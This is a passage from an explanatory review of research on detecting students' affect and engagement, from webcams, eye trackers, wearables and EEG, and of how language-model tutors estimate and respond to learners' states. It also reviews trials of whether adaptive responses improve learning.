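| Frustration | 13.5% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.556 | 0.623 |
| Boredom | 4.3% | 0.610 | 0.594 | 0.546 | 0.598 |

The camera was best at detecting delight and off-task behaviour, which are also the easiest for a person to see. It was much worse at detecting boredom, confusion and frustration, the states a tutor has most reason to act on.

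Even these figures may be slightly too high, because the first study tried many combinations of classifier and time window and reported the best result for each state. The confusion result is also based on only about 40 observations, and its AUC fell to 0.573 in the follow-up, which used a different test procedure and a somewhat different set of moments.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when the state it detects is rare. Students were delighted in 2.9 per cent of the moments used to test the delight detector. It caught 68.5 per cent of those moments and wrongly flagged 16.9 per cent of the others. In 1,000 moments, it would report delight correctly about 20 times and wrongly about 164 times, so roughly one report in nine would be right.

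### When the camera can't find the face

These results exclude the 34 per cent of observations in which the software could not find the face (25 per cent) or found it for less than a second (9 per cent). Students turned away, moved quickly, rested their chins on their hands or sat in poor light.

The log was available for 94 per cent of observations, so the researchers tried two ways of combining it with the camera data in the follow-up. In feature-level fusion, they trained one detector on the facial and log features together, which only works when both kinds of data are present. In decision-level fusion, they trained a face detector and a log detector separately, and a third classifier learned how much weight to give each one's output. If the face was missing, the third classifier received a neutral 0.5 in place of the face detector's output.

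Combining the two barely improved accuracy. On moments with both kinds of data, average AUC was 0.667 for the face alone and 0.671 for decision-level fusion. This is in line with a review of 90 such systems cited by Bosch and colleagues. In that review, combining channels beat the best single channel by a median of 6.6 per cent, and the gains were about three times as large for acted emotions as for natural ones.

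Fusion did raise the share of observations the system could classify, from 65 to 98 per cent. But when the face was missing, the combined detector's average AUC was only 0.583, against 0.694 when it was present. A tutor that used this system would be close to guessing for about a third of the lesson, and it would need to allow for that before interrupting a student.

Confusion was the only state detected better from the log than from the face, which makes sense because the log records whether a student is making progress. Feature-level fusion raised the AUC for confusion to 0.663. For engaged concentration, the log was no better than chance, although log detectors for ASSISTments reached about 0.7 for the same state. A drawing game probably provides much less evidence than a mathematics tutor, which records a steady stream of right and wrong answers.

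### Newer video models

Recent systems skip the hand-made features and train neural networks on the video itself. Vedernikov (2026), in *PriorNet*, reports some of the strongest results so far on two public collections of webcam clips, both with four levels of engagement:

- On EngageNet, which has 11,311 clips of 127 people aged 18 to 37, PriorNet chose the right level 73.6 per cent of the time. Three experts had labelled each clip. The test used the public validation set of 11 people who did not appear in the training data.
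- On DAiSEE, which has 9,068 ten-second clips of 112 people, it was right 69.1 per cent of the time on a held-out test set, also of new people. The best of the 22 earlier results listed in the paper was 67.5 per cent.

The DAiSEE accuracy figure hardly reflects how well a program recognises low engagement, which matters most to a tutor. According to *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026), the test set has only 4 clips at the lowest level of engagement and about 850 at each of the top two, so a program that gave every clip the same high rating would be right nearly half the time. DAiSEE also has labels for frustration, and *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* (2026) found that four of the five deep networks it rebuilt caught less than 40 per cent of the rarer frustration cases. Most earlier papers on DAiSEE report accuracy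 alone.

The labels are also other people's opinions. Ten annotators voted on each DAiSEE clip, as *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025) explains, and they could judge only what a ten-second clip showed them. PriorNet was also tested on two smaller collections in which people reported their own state every 40 seconds. The measure there was F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases caught):

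F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

PriorNet's F1, weighted by how common each category is, was 0.78 for 15 people who reported whether they were focused on an online lecture and 0.515 for 32 people who rated their engagement with varied material.

One of PriorNet's improvements is relevant to the missing faces in the physics classroom. Most systems discard frames in which they can't find a face, but PriorNet replaces them with blank frames so that the network can learn how missing faces relate to engagement. This change alone raised accuracy on EngageNet from 68.9 to 71.2 per cent, more than either of the other two changes did. A student whose face is out of view may have turned to talk to someone, but she may also have leaned over to write.

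### Do faces show what learners feel?

All of this assumes that faces carry information about feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of research on anger, fear, happiness and other basic emotions by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, challenged that assumption. They accepted that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people also often get angry without scowling and often scowl for other reasons, and expressions vary with culture and situation. On this view, a program that infers anger from a scowl will often be wrong, even if it measures the scowl accurately.

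The objection is even stronger for the states that matter in learning. Psychologists have spent decades trying to match basic emotions to facial movements, but Bosch and colleagues note that little comparable work exists on confusion or boredom. They call it "an entirely open question" whether these states are linked to facial movements at all.

They also describe a study by Hoque and colleagues in which people smiled in 10 per cent of cases when acting frustrated, but in 90 per cent when they really were frustrated. Software that treated every smile as happiness would misread nearly all of the people who were really frustrated. Yet a classifier that Hoque and colleagues trained on how smiles changed over time told frustrated smiles from delighted ones 92 per cent of the time.

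That result suggests the usual defence of these detectors, which is that a detector only has to learn which movements go with which labels among these students, using this software, rather than what expressions mean in general. Researchers can check this by testing the detector on students who were not in its training data. The physics detectors passed that test for every state, though often narrowly.

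I think the defence works, but it covers less than vendors of emotion-reading software would like.

A detector trained on one group of students in one game has to be tested again before it is used elsewhere, and a general-purpose product that labels faces "happy" or "angry" has not had that testing. BROMP observers also judge partly by facial expressions, so a face detector can agree with an observer because both misread the same frown.

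The classroom figures suggest that a cheap webcam in a noisy room provides some information about how a trained observer would describe a student, even one the system has never seen. That might be enough to compare two versions of a lesson across a whole class, but it isn't enough to tell Ana's tutor whether she is bored.

### Where the eyes rest

An eye tracker estimates where on the screen a person is looking, many times a second. Software divides the record into fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. Looking away is fairly easy to detect, as *Moment-to-Moment Detection of Internal Thought from Eye Vergence Behaviour* (2019) points out, and a system called GazeTutor responded to it with a message. Mind wandering is harder to detect, because a student can look at a diagram while thinking about something else.

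Hutt, Krasich and colleagues, in *Automated Gaze-Based Mind Wandering Detection during Computerized Learning in Classrooms* (2019), put $99 eye trackers on laptops in a high-school biology class. The 135 students worked with GuruTutor, a conversational tutor. Every 90 to 120 seconds the program beeped and asked whether they had been zoning out, and their answers served as the labels for mind wandering. The researchers calculated 57 features from the 30 seconds before each beep, such as the number of fixations and the speed of saccades.

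Students whose minds were wandering tended to look at fewer places for longer, which fits the idea that the eyes take in less when attention turns inward. The difference was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations for the number of fixations, which means the gaze of many attentive students resembled that of distracted ones.

The study reports an F1 of 0.59 for the detector, which doesn't match the error rates it also reports. The detector caught 65 per cent of mind wandering and wrongly flagged 52 per cent of attentive moments. Minds were wandering at 23 per cent of the beeps, so those rates imply an F1 of about 0.38.

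The figures from a live test on 39 new students are more consistent. During the lesson, the detector caught 55 per cent of mind wandering and wrongly flagged 48 per cent of attentive moments, for an F1 of 0.40. Hutt and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 0.24, the score of a random guesser that raises alarms only as often as minds wander. But the detector raised alarms about half the time, and random guessing at that rate would score about 0.35. By that comparison, the detector was only slightly better than chance.

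Gaze still did better than the face. On moments with good data from both, the two gaze detectors had F1 scores of 0.45 and 0.49, while the two face detectors had scores of 0.31 and 0.30. Combining gaze and face data did not improve on gaze alone.

Gaze data can also help detect boredom and curiosity, but more slowly. *Predicting Affect from Gaze Data During Interaction with an Intelligent Tutoring System*, by Jaques, Conati and colleagues, used data from 51 undergraduates studying the circulatory system. Curious students used the table of contents more, while bored students' eyes jumped between parts of the screen without settling. The best classifiers matched students' own reports 69 per cent of the time for boredom (kappa 0.33) and 73 per cent for curiosity (kappa 0.42). These were peak results at particular points in the session, based on 14 minutes of gaze data. Accuracy generally fell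 with shorter windows, which is a problem for a tutor meant to respond within seconds.

### Posture, voice, skin, pulse and brain

A pressure-sensitive chair records how a student's weight shifts as she leans forward, slumps or fidgets. Researchers usually treat these movements as signs of interest or boredom. In one comparison that Jaques and colleagues cite, posture predicted boredom with 70 per cent accuracy, against 64 per cent for dialogue and 60 per cent for the face. In an early study of children's interest by Kapoor and Picard, data from the chair alone gave 82 per cent accuracy, and adding data from the face and the log raised that to 87 per cent.

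Voice detectors have used features such as pitch, loudness and pauses to predict disengagement and mind wandering. Of the 90 systems in the review of fusion, 82 per cent used audio, more than any other channel the review named. Audio is of little use when students type their answers, and neither the physics study nor the biology study recorded it.

Skin conductance rises with sweating, so it is a sign of arousal, but it does not show whether the arousal comes from excitement or frustration. Optical sensors in wristbands measure the pulse from changes in blood volume, and software uses this to calculate heart rate and its variability. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the EEG signal into frequency bands, such as theta (4 to 8 cycles a second) and alpha (8 to 13), and measures the power in each band or how the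 signals from different electrodes vary together.

In *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings*, Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026) compared how well many of these sensors detect mind wandering. They ran 13 kinds of model on 14 datasets, using learners' own reports as labels, and tested every model on people whose data had not been used to train it. The table shows a selection of the results, with the AUC of the model that had the best F1 on each dataset.

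| Sensor | Task and place | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-grade eye tracker | Teaching videos, laboratory | 43 | 0.675 |
| Skin conductance and pulse | Recorded lecture, laboratory | 66 | 0.654 |
| Webcam eye tracking | Reading and listening, home | 47 | 0.622 |
| Webcam eye tracking | Reading, home | 111 | 0.506 |
| Face video | Reading, laboratory | 94 | 0.600 |
| Face video | Online lecture, home | 10 | 0.555 |
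| EEG | Teaching videos, laboratory | 14 | 0.591 |
| EEG | University lectures, classroom | 15 | 0.546 |

Each test used only about a tenth of the people, so any single figure could easily change with a different group. One EEG dataset from a laboratory attention task gave an AUC of 0.891, but it had 12 participants, so only one or two were in the test. Small samples also explain why researchers disagree here about whether combining signals helps. The team that collected the lecture data in the second row found that combining face, gaze and body signals worked best, while Bodonhelyi and colleagues found that it did no better than chance on the same data.

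Some of the impressive EEG results in earlier papers come from testing on the same people who supplied the training data. The original study of the 14 people watching videos reported an AUC of 0.876 when tested this way, compared with the 0.591 in the table for new people. Brain signals differ greatly between people, so a school that wanted the higher figure would first have to collect labelled recordings from every student.

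Smartwatches are easier to wear than electrodes, but they have not worked well in class either. Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation*, used recordings of 57 students in real lessons. Experts had rated the students' attention from 1 to 5. Always predicting the average rating gave a mean error of 0.312 points. A model using heart rate and wrist movement had an error of 0.313, one using face images 0.287, and one using all these data 0.283. The comparison may favour the camera, because an expert can see a student's face but not her pulse. Even so, face images reduced the error by only 8 per cent, and adding the watch data reduced it further by less than the variation between training runs.

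## How do language-model tutors read a learner's state from conversation?

A student who types to a tutor can say what she did and where she got lost, which clicks and camera images rarely show. Some language-model tutors reply to what she writes and keep no separate record of what it implies about her. Others estimate her state from each message, store the estimate, and use it to decide how to teach.

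### One exchange, two designs

Suppose Ana is solving 5 − 2x = 11. She types that she subtracted 5, got 2x = 6 and thinks x = 3, and she ends with two question marks. She has dropped a minus sign and seems unsure.

In the implicit design, the program sends the language model the whole conversation, along with standing instructions such as to guide students without giving answers. Everything in the conversation affects which words the model is likely to generate next. Ana's doubtful message with a sign error makes a gentle question about the sign more likely, so the model praises her subtraction and asks what happened to the minus in front of 2x. Ana writes "oh ok, next one?" and gets another equation. The reply may have suited her well, but the program has no record that she was confused or that she has trouble with signs.

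In the explicit design, the program first has a model label Ana's message as showing that she subtracted the constant correctly, mishandled a negative coefficient and sounded unsure. The program then lowers its estimate for negative coefficients from 0.50 to 0.20, using the guess, slip and learning rates from her factorising problems. The designers' rule has unsure students below 0.40 test their own answers, so the language model asks Ana to substitute 3 for x and see whether 5 − 6 equals 11. When she writes "oh ok, next one?", the program finds no evidence that she has understood, so it leaves the estimate at 0.20 and picks another equation with a negative coefficient. It can do the same next week.

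A teacher can inspect the explicit estimate, and a researcher can check it against a test, but its errors last longer. If the labelling model mistook a typing slip for a misconception, the low estimate would carry over into Ana's later sessions, whereas the implicit tutor might correct the mistake as soon as she wrote her next line. Designers can combine the two by writing the stored estimate into the language model's instructions, but then they have to check that the replies change.

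### Tracing knowledge through a dialogue

Knowledge tracing needs a sequence of right and wrong answers on known skills, which a conversation doesn't directly provide. *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (Scarlatos, Baker and Lan, 2024) extracts such a sequence from chats about mathematics. It treats each tutor message that sets a task and the student's reply as one step.

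OpenAI's GPT-4o first tagged each step with the skills it required, using the Common Core standards, a list of mathematical skills that many American states have adopted. It chose from 11 broad domains, then from the clusters within them, then from individual standards. It separately labeled each reply correct or incorrect, and set aside steps where correctness did not apply, such as off-topic remarks.

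A smaller language model, a version of Llama 3.1, then estimated mastery. For each skill, it read the conversation so far and had to answer "True" or "False" to whether the student had mastered it. The relative probability of "True" served as the estimate. The researchers trained the model so that the average of these estimates predicted whether the next reply would be right. For K skills with mastery estimates m₁ to m_K:

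P(correct reply) = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_K) / K

Averaging lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. A student at 0.9 on one skill and 0.1 on the other has a predicted chance of 0.5 with averaging and 0.09 with multiplying. Averaging predicted better, although multiplying seems more natural if a task requires both skills.

One of the chats came from Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor. The student had to find a point Y on the line from X to Z, with XY three times as long as YZ. When the tutor asked what information mattered, the four mastery estimates averaged 0.53, and the student correctly worked out the length of XZ. The tutor then asked how to use that length to find Y. The two relevant estimates averaged 0.33, and the student wrongly divided the length by 3 instead of 4.

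Both predictions were right, but the model's mastery estimate for dividing a line in a given ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.35 straight after a correct answer. Bayesian knowledge tracing would have raised it. Scarlatos and colleagues think the model inferred from the wording that the second question was harder. If so, the estimate partly measures the difficulty of the current question, and a tutor could not safely use it to decide when a student has practised enough.

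On 153 chats between real students and Khanmigo, the method had an AUC of 0.658, against 0.525 for Bayesian knowledge tracing and 0.532 for deep knowledge tracing. The older methods had little data to learn from, since the chats contained only 623 labelled steps across 164 skills. The new method ranked replies better than chance, but it classified only 58.0 per cent of them correctly as right or wrong, compared with 57.8 per cent for always guessing "right". On a much larger set of dialogues, in which GPT-3.5 played the students, its AUC was 0.767.

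GPT-4o's labels also contain errors. It judged the last reply in a Khanmigo chat correctly 75.8 per cent of the time. On the subset of replies that mathematics teachers also judged, GPT-4o was correct 83.3 per cent of the time and the teachers 85.6 per cent. It labelled each chat only after reading the whole of it, which a live tutor could not do.

*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) used such estimates to choose what a tutor writes. The paper used the tracing model to predict whether a student would answer correctly after each possible reply, and trained a tutor to prefer replies that scored well on both this prediction and a teaching rubric. In one example, GPT-4o gave a struggling student half the solution, while the trained tutor asked her only for the cost of half a dozen items. The rubric matters because a tutor rewarded only when the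 student answers correctly could give away the solution or ask something trivial.

### Reading confusion from wording

*Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) looked for confusion in StudyChat, a public collection of 16,851 exchanges between 203 students and a chatbot. The students used GPT-4o mini for help with programming assignments in an undergraduate course on artificial intelligence. Another language model, Gemma 4, labelled a message as confused if the student repeated a question, rephrased the same difficulty or made the same error again. Two people independently labelled 150 exchanges, and the model's labels agreed with theirs with kappas of 0.92 and 0.95.

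Anyone reading a chat can see that a student has asked the same thing twice, whereas classroom observers agree less about students' affect. As with gaming, readers can agree on the pattern without knowing what the student was thinking or feeling.

The definition also misses a student's first admission that she is lost, because the label requires her to still be confused after an earlier reply. The method also cannot follow students who stop writing. Of the 1,912 messages labeled as confusion, 194 were the student's last in that chat, and those students may have understood the reply, asked a friend or given up.

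A tutor can avoid some of this guesswork by asking students to report their own state. *ITAS* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) describes a prototype in which a language model had to infer when a student was ready to move on. The model sometimes missed a student's plain statement that she was ready, and sometimes moved on too early. The developers then let students select a tag (Ready, Hint, Media or Confusion), which reduced these errors in simulated runs. They dropped the tags from the version they used in a real quantum computing course, because students there advance by submitting work for checking, so the tutor no longer has to judge their readiness.

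### How many research tutors use an explicit estimate?

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of conversational tutors from 2022 to August 2026. Few explicitly estimated the learner's state.

| What the study included | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of teaching quality, beyond correct answers | 77 |
| An explicit teaching strategy | 62 |
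| An outcome for the learner or the task | 34 |
| An explicit estimate of the learner's state | 20 |
| An estimate that selected or changed a later action | 14 |
| Measured learning in real people | 10 |
| State, resulting action, teaching strategy and outcome together | 9 |

Researchers who estimate a learner's state usually use the estimate, as 14 of the 20 did. There is a larger shortage of studies that estimate the state at all and then track the effects on an outcome.

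The percentages do not describe the whole field, because Adak and colleagues found papers through major conferences, journals and citation trails. They also coded unclear cases as absent, so they may have undercounted. The 88 include datasets, benchmarks and simulated students, which nobody would expect to contain all four parts. A tutor with no explicit estimate of the student's state may still respond well to confusion, but the coding would not detect this.

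The nine more complete studies also don't show that adaptation works. The coding required the four parts to be present in one study, but not that the estimate was accurate, that the adaptation caused the outcome, or that the tutor used the outcome to update its estimate. At least three of the nine did not measure learning in people. Deciding what counted as an outcome also took judgement. The coding lists an outcome for 34 studies, but only 27 reach the same paper's level of evidence for effects on tasks or behaviour.

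### Does the help change when the student does?

Researchers can test a tutor's sensitivity directly by changing the information it receives about the student and comparing its replies. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, did this with 75 half-minute extracts from sessions in which ten students solved equations in the algebra tutor Lynnette with a parent's help. They asked three language models to suggest messages the parent could send, giving them the problem, the student's correct and incorrect steps, the hints the student had seen, the skills involved and the tutor's recommended next step. They then removed each of the five kinds of information about the student's work in turn, which produced 1,350 outputs in all.

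To compare the outputs, they converted each into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. Only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing information showed a significant change, with Llama 3 70B writing different suggestions when the student's errors were withheld (p = 0.035). With 15 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about half the time.

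The result is weak evidence that the models ignored the student, because the test was hard to pass. The researchers shuffled the outputs to estimate how much difference to expect by chance, so most of the shuffled pairs came from different scenarios. Hiding one detail about a student would rarely change a suggestion as much as switching to another student's problem. Some of the details also overlapped, since a model given the wrong step hardly needs the name of the skill involved. In addition, all three models date from 2024.

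The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, received the highest ratings for teaching quality, although it sometimes produced garbled text. It often suggested asking the student what she thought she should do next, which is good advice for almost any student and equation. A tutor can therefore score well on teaching quality without reading the student's work.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning minds or generic tutors?*, ran a cleaner comparison using GuideEval, the confusion benchmark that Sharmin and colleagues cite. GuideEval keeps the earlier conversation the same and changes only the student's last message, which shows that she is right or wrong, or that she understands or is confused. They built its 5,177 cases from 800 real dialogues about middle-school science, writing some student messages and altering others to complete the pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies, and its scores matched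 human scores in 89 to 97 per cent of the cases checked.

| Model | Confirms a right answer | Corrects a wrong answer | Changes its explanation after a wrong answer | Changes its explanation after stated confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
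| Qwen3-32B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| SocraticLM, built for teaching | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Most of the models adapted more readily when a student wrote that she was confused than when she gave a wrong answer. With a wrong answer, the tutor has to notice the error and work out what misunderstanding might have caused it. This is a problem for students like Ana, who may state a wrong answer with full confidence.

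In the second column, a reply earned a full point for saying outright that the answer was wrong and half a point for implying it, so Claude Sonnet 4's 0.48 does not mean that it missed half the errors. The rating in Borchers and Shou instead rewarded indirect correction, so the same sentence could score well on one measure and lose marks on the other. The last two columns avoid this disagreement because they record only whether the tutor changed its explanation.

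Liu and colleagues also tried to train the behaviour into a small model, Qwen3-8B. Training it on finished replies alone made its teaching worse. Adding the reasoning behind each reply to the training data brought the largest improvements in most cases.

More recent models still have trouble with students who have learning and behavioural difficulties. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 923 dialogues built from published case studies of such students. Even the best model met a scoring criterion in only 55.8 per cent of cases when it had to write its own reply. The models did better when choosing a strategy from a list, which suggests that they often identify what would help but fail to adapt it to the individual student.

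### What an ordinary chatbot does with a confused student

Students often use a general chatbot with no teaching instructions. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,637 chatbot replies to the 203 StudyChat students. The chatbot's only standing instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." It gave a complete solution in 55.2 per cent of replies and explained an approach that the student still had to apply in 40.3 per cent. Only 43 replies gave a hint, and 288 asked students to reason or try for themselves.

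The share of complete solutions is probably an underestimate. On 300 replies that people had also labelled, the automatic classifier mislabelled 57 solutions as explanations and 9 explanations as solutions.

The chatbot gave nearly everyone a lot of help, and the amount varied only slightly with the request. On a scale from 0 (no real help) to 4 (a full solution), replies averaged 3.72 when students asked for something to be written and 3.27 when they asked questions about their own work or its context. This help didn't clearly improve or harm their exam results. Adding the average level of help to a model that already included earlier grades and question types explained only another 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in scores, which could have been due to chance. The data included too few hints to show much about the effect of giving more.

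Sharmin and colleagues used the same chats to see what followed 1,718 confused messages from 152 students. They recorded whether the chatbot's reply contained an example, comparison or analogy, whether it offered encouragement or acknowledged the difficulty, and how long it was. They then checked the student's next message for renewed confusion or signs of understanding.

- After replies with an example, comparison or analogy, 21.1 per cent of students showed understanding, against 11.2 per cent after other replies. The odds were about twice as high after allowing for length and encouragement. Renewed confusion was also less common (15.6 against 26.4 per cent), but after the same adjustment the difference was borderline.
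- Encouragement made no detectable difference to either outcome.
- Replies averaged 442 words. Each additional 100 words went with 20 per cent lower odds of understanding and 10 per cent higher odds of renewed confusion.

The first result is based on only 90 replies, about 19 of which were followed by signs of understanding. The measure of understanding was also generous, because it counted students who moved to a new topic without further complaint, as Ana did with "oh ok, next one?". Even so, nearly two thirds of the confused messages led to neither outcome.

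The link between long explanations and lasting confusion may partly reflect hard problems, which tend to produce both, so shortening an explanation might not help the student. Sharmin and colleagues call for experiments that vary length and examples separately. Until someone runs them, a short reply with one concrete example is a reasonable guess at what will help a confused student, and encouragement is no substitute for it.

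### What commercial tutors remember

A persistent learner profile is a record that a tutor carries from one conversation to the next. It might contain mastery estimates, or just a note that a student tends to lose minus signs. The tutor has to find the relevant part, work out what it implies now, and change its teaching to match. Each of these steps can fail separately. Adak and colleagues cite a study of Spanish tutoring in which language models drifted away from the proficiency level they had been told to use.

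Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) reported that OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025 using custom system instructions. It therefore began as a version of the implicit design. According to Aguirre's *ChatGPT Edu Study Mode Now Available*, it asks students about their goals and skill level and checks their understanding with open-ended questions. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI acknowledged that this approach would lead to some inconsistent behaviour and said it was still exploring ways to track progress across conversations.

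According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, study mode may also use saved memories or past chats if the student has memory turned on. This can help it avoid repeating an explanation that failed last week. But a remembered remark about fractions is not an estimate of how likely the student is to have mastered them, and it may not change when the student gets the next ten fraction problems right.

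In 2025, Google added a Guided Learning mode to Gemini, and Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude. Both start by asking questions instead of giving answers.

Khan Academy already records students' practice in detail. But when a student opens Khanmigo during an exercise, it is given the current problem and not, automatically, her recent performance, skill level or sticking points, according to Khan Academy. The organisation has tested giving Khanmigo students' recent attempts, skill levels and progress on earlier topics as well. That would combine the two designs, with the exercises supplying an explicit estimate of the learner's state and the language model writing the replies.

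*Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms* (Carter, 2026) describes new Khanmigo features built on Google's Gemini models, including interactive diagrams. *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors* (Meyer) describes how Khanmigo's icon began to expand and offer help one second after a page loaded, before the tutor became always-on in 2026. After one second, a student has given no sign on that page of whether she needs help.

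## Does acting on the estimate help people learn?

To justify the sensing, a tutor that estimates students' states has to help them learn more than a tutor that gives everyone the same help. Khanmigo offered every student the same help when its icon expanded one second after a page loaded, which required no estimate of anyone's state. Some of the best-known trials did not test whether adaptive help works better than uniform help, because they compared the adaptive tutor with one that gave no extra help.

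### What a tutor can do about confusion or boredom

Suppose Ana has been stuck on an equation for a minute, and the tutor calculates a 0.7 probability that she is confused. Its designers could have it respond with:

- a hint or a fuller explanation
- an easier task, or a harder one for a student who is bored because the work is too simple
- encouragement, perhaps from an on-screen character with a sympathetic face
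- a message that redirects her attention and repeats what she missed
- an alert to her teacher
- nothing yet, so that she has time to work it out

D'Mello and colleagues sort such responses with a scheme from the psychology of emotion. A person can change the situation that causes a feeling, where her attention goes, how she interprets what is happening, or how she expresses the feeling. A tutor can change the situation by giving the student an easier task, or change only her interpretation by telling her that most people find the topic hard.

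Knowing a learner's state often isn't enough to choose a response. Boredom can come from work that is too hard or too easy, so two bored students may need opposite changes. Telling them why algebra is valuable may help neither. D'Mello and colleagues cite a study in which students with low competence in mathematics valued it less after researchers told them how relevant it was to their lives, apparently because they found the message threatening.

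### The comparison that credits the sensing

In a hypothetical trial, students who get no extra help average 60 on a final test, and students who get an explanation whenever the tutor detects confusion average 66. The explanations might have helped just as much at any other time. To find out whether detection mattered, researchers need a third group that gets the same explanations just as often, but at random moments. If this group also averages 66, the detector contributed nothing and the designers can remove it. If it averages 62, timing the explanations to detected confusion accounted for 4 of the 6 points.

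A study that gives one group help at random times still needs a group that gets no help, because badly timed explanations might distract people. If they do, a detector could beat random help and still do no better than giving none. Researchers can also compare the detector with help given to everyone on a fixed schedule, which is what a school without sensors would probably do.

The table shows what each of six experiments compared. The first four appear in D'Mello and colleagues' review, and the last two in *Detecting and Addressing Frustration in a Serious Game for Military Training* (DeFalco, Rowe and colleagues, 2017).

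| System | What triggered the response | Learners | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective AutoTutor | Boredom, confusion or frustration, estimated from dialogue, posture and face | 84 | The same tutor without emotional responses |
| Affective learning companion | Face, posture, skin and mouse pressure | 61 | Prerecorded movements |
| GazeTutor | Signs of inattention in the learner's gaze | 48 | The same tutor without gaze responses |
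| UNC-ITSPOKE | A right answer that sounded uncertain | 72 | No extra help, and the same help at random |
| Combat-medic game, message test | Frustration, estimated from the log | 124 | Other messages, and no messages |
| Combat-medic game, timing test | Frustration, estimated from the log | 90 | The same messages on a fixed schedule, and (by accident) no messages |

### Sympathy and encouragement

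Affective AutoTutor responds to a learner's feelings with words, a facial expression and a tone of voice. A mildly bored student hears that the material can be dull and that the tutor will help her get through it. A confused student hears that the material is confusing and that she will understand it if she keeps going. The replies are worded to attribute the problem to the material so that students don't blame themselves.

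In *A Time for Emoting*, D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned learners to the affective version or the ordinary AutoTutor for two 30-minute sessions. People who knew little about the subject learned more from the affective version, but only in the second session. People who already knew a lot learned less from it in the first session. Users of the affective version also did better on later tests that required them to transfer what they had learned.

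The trial is thin evidence that reassurance helps people who are struggling and irritates people who aren't, although the pattern makes sense and the designers warned about irritating knowledgeable students. With two levels of knowledge and two sessions, the researchers had four chances to find a difference, and dividing 84 people left small groups. The trial also can't show whether the tutor needed sensors to decide when to offer sympathy, because the ordinary tutor never offered any.

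Burleson and Picard's study of a learning companion came closer to testing the sensing itself. Children aged 11 to 13 worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs, alongside an animated character. For some children, the character copied their expression and posture after a four-second delay, swayed more when they gripped the mouse harder, and reddened when their skin showed signs of physiological arousal. For others, its movements came from recordings of average participants, so it was still lively but did not respond to the child. The researchers also varied whether the character talked about the puzzle or told children that the mind, like a muscle, grows stronger with effort.

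None of this made a significant difference to the children's perseverance, frustration, motivation or bond with the character. In a later search through the data, girls who got both the copying and the supportive messages reported less frustration than girls who got only one of them. Each group had only seven or eight children, so this result justifies another study but is weak evidence of an effect.

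Another team added motivational messages to the algebra tutor Aplusix and inferred students' feelings from how many steps they took and how long they spent. The 80 learners preferred this version but learned no more from it.

Some emotional support needs no sensing. In an experiment that D'Mello and colleagues describe, 93 people spent 45 minutes studying the US Constitution and Bill of Rights. One group looked for errors in the text while pretending that the task was a test for a copy-editing job with a leading law firm. A second group looked for errors without the story, and a third simply studied the text. The people with the imaginary job learned more and were less confused and frustrated than those in either of the other groups. They were also more engaged than the people who simply studied. A follow-up with 138 people again found benefits. Everyone in the imaginary-job group got the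 same instruction at the start, so a designer worried about boredom could try something similar before installing a camera.

### Encouraging cadets in a game they can't win

DeFalco and colleagues used TC3Sim, a game in which US Army medics practise treating casualties under fire. They connected it to GIFT, an Army software framework for building tutors, and recruited cadets at West Point. In an initial study of 119 cadets, those who were more frustrated learned less, so the researchers decided to respond to frustration.

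Their next experiment tested what the messages should contain. A detector examined the log 20 seconds at a time. When its confidence that the cadet was frustrated passed 0.5, the game displayed a message, with at most one per scenario. Two of the five scenarios included a casualty who would die whatever the cadet did, to make frustration likely. Some cadets got messages meant to raise their self-efficacy, the belief that they could succeed if they persisted. One began "Difficult doesn't mean impossible." Other cadets got messages about the value of medical skills, the duties of a soldier, or bleeding and the history of medics, and some got no messages.

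Cadets who read the self-efficacy messages gained 1.17 points on a 20-question test, compared with 0.68 for those who read the facts and 0.43 for those who read nothing. Both differences were significant in an analysis that accounted for frustration.

The final scores make this result less impressive. The three groups finished almost level, at 14.33, 14.24 and 14.30. The self-efficacy group gained more mainly because it started lower, at 13.17 against 13.56 and 13.87. A group that happens to score low on one test tends to do better on the next, whatever happens in between. The experiment also couldn't show whether detection was useful, because all the messages depended on the same detector.

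The final experiment kept the self-efficacy messages and varied their timing. One group got them when the log detector found frustration. Another was supposed to get them when a Kinect motion sensor detected frustration from posture. A third got them on a fixed schedule, based on the average times the detector had responded in the previous experiment.

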